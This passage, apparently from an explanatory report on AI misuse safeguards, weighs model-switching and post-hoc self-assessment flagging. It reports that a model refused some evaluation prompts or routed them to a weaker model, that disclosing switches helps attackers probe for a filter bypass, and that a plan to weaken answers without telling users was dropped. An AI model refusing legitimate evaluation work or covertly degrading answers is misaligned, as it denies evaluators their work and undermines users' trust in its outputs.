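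Switching models also has drawbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. Telling users about a switch also lets attackers know that their prompt was flagged, which helps them search for a way past the filter. Anthropic planned to weaken some answers about developing language models without telling the user, but dropped the secrecy within days, after researchers objected that they could no longer trust the results.

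The mildest response is to let the conversation continue and flag it for later investigation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. That FPR is 20 times the refusal rate of the final design above, but users never see these flags. The system can help Anthropic find misuse and improve its other filters, but it can't stop a harmful answer that the model has already given.
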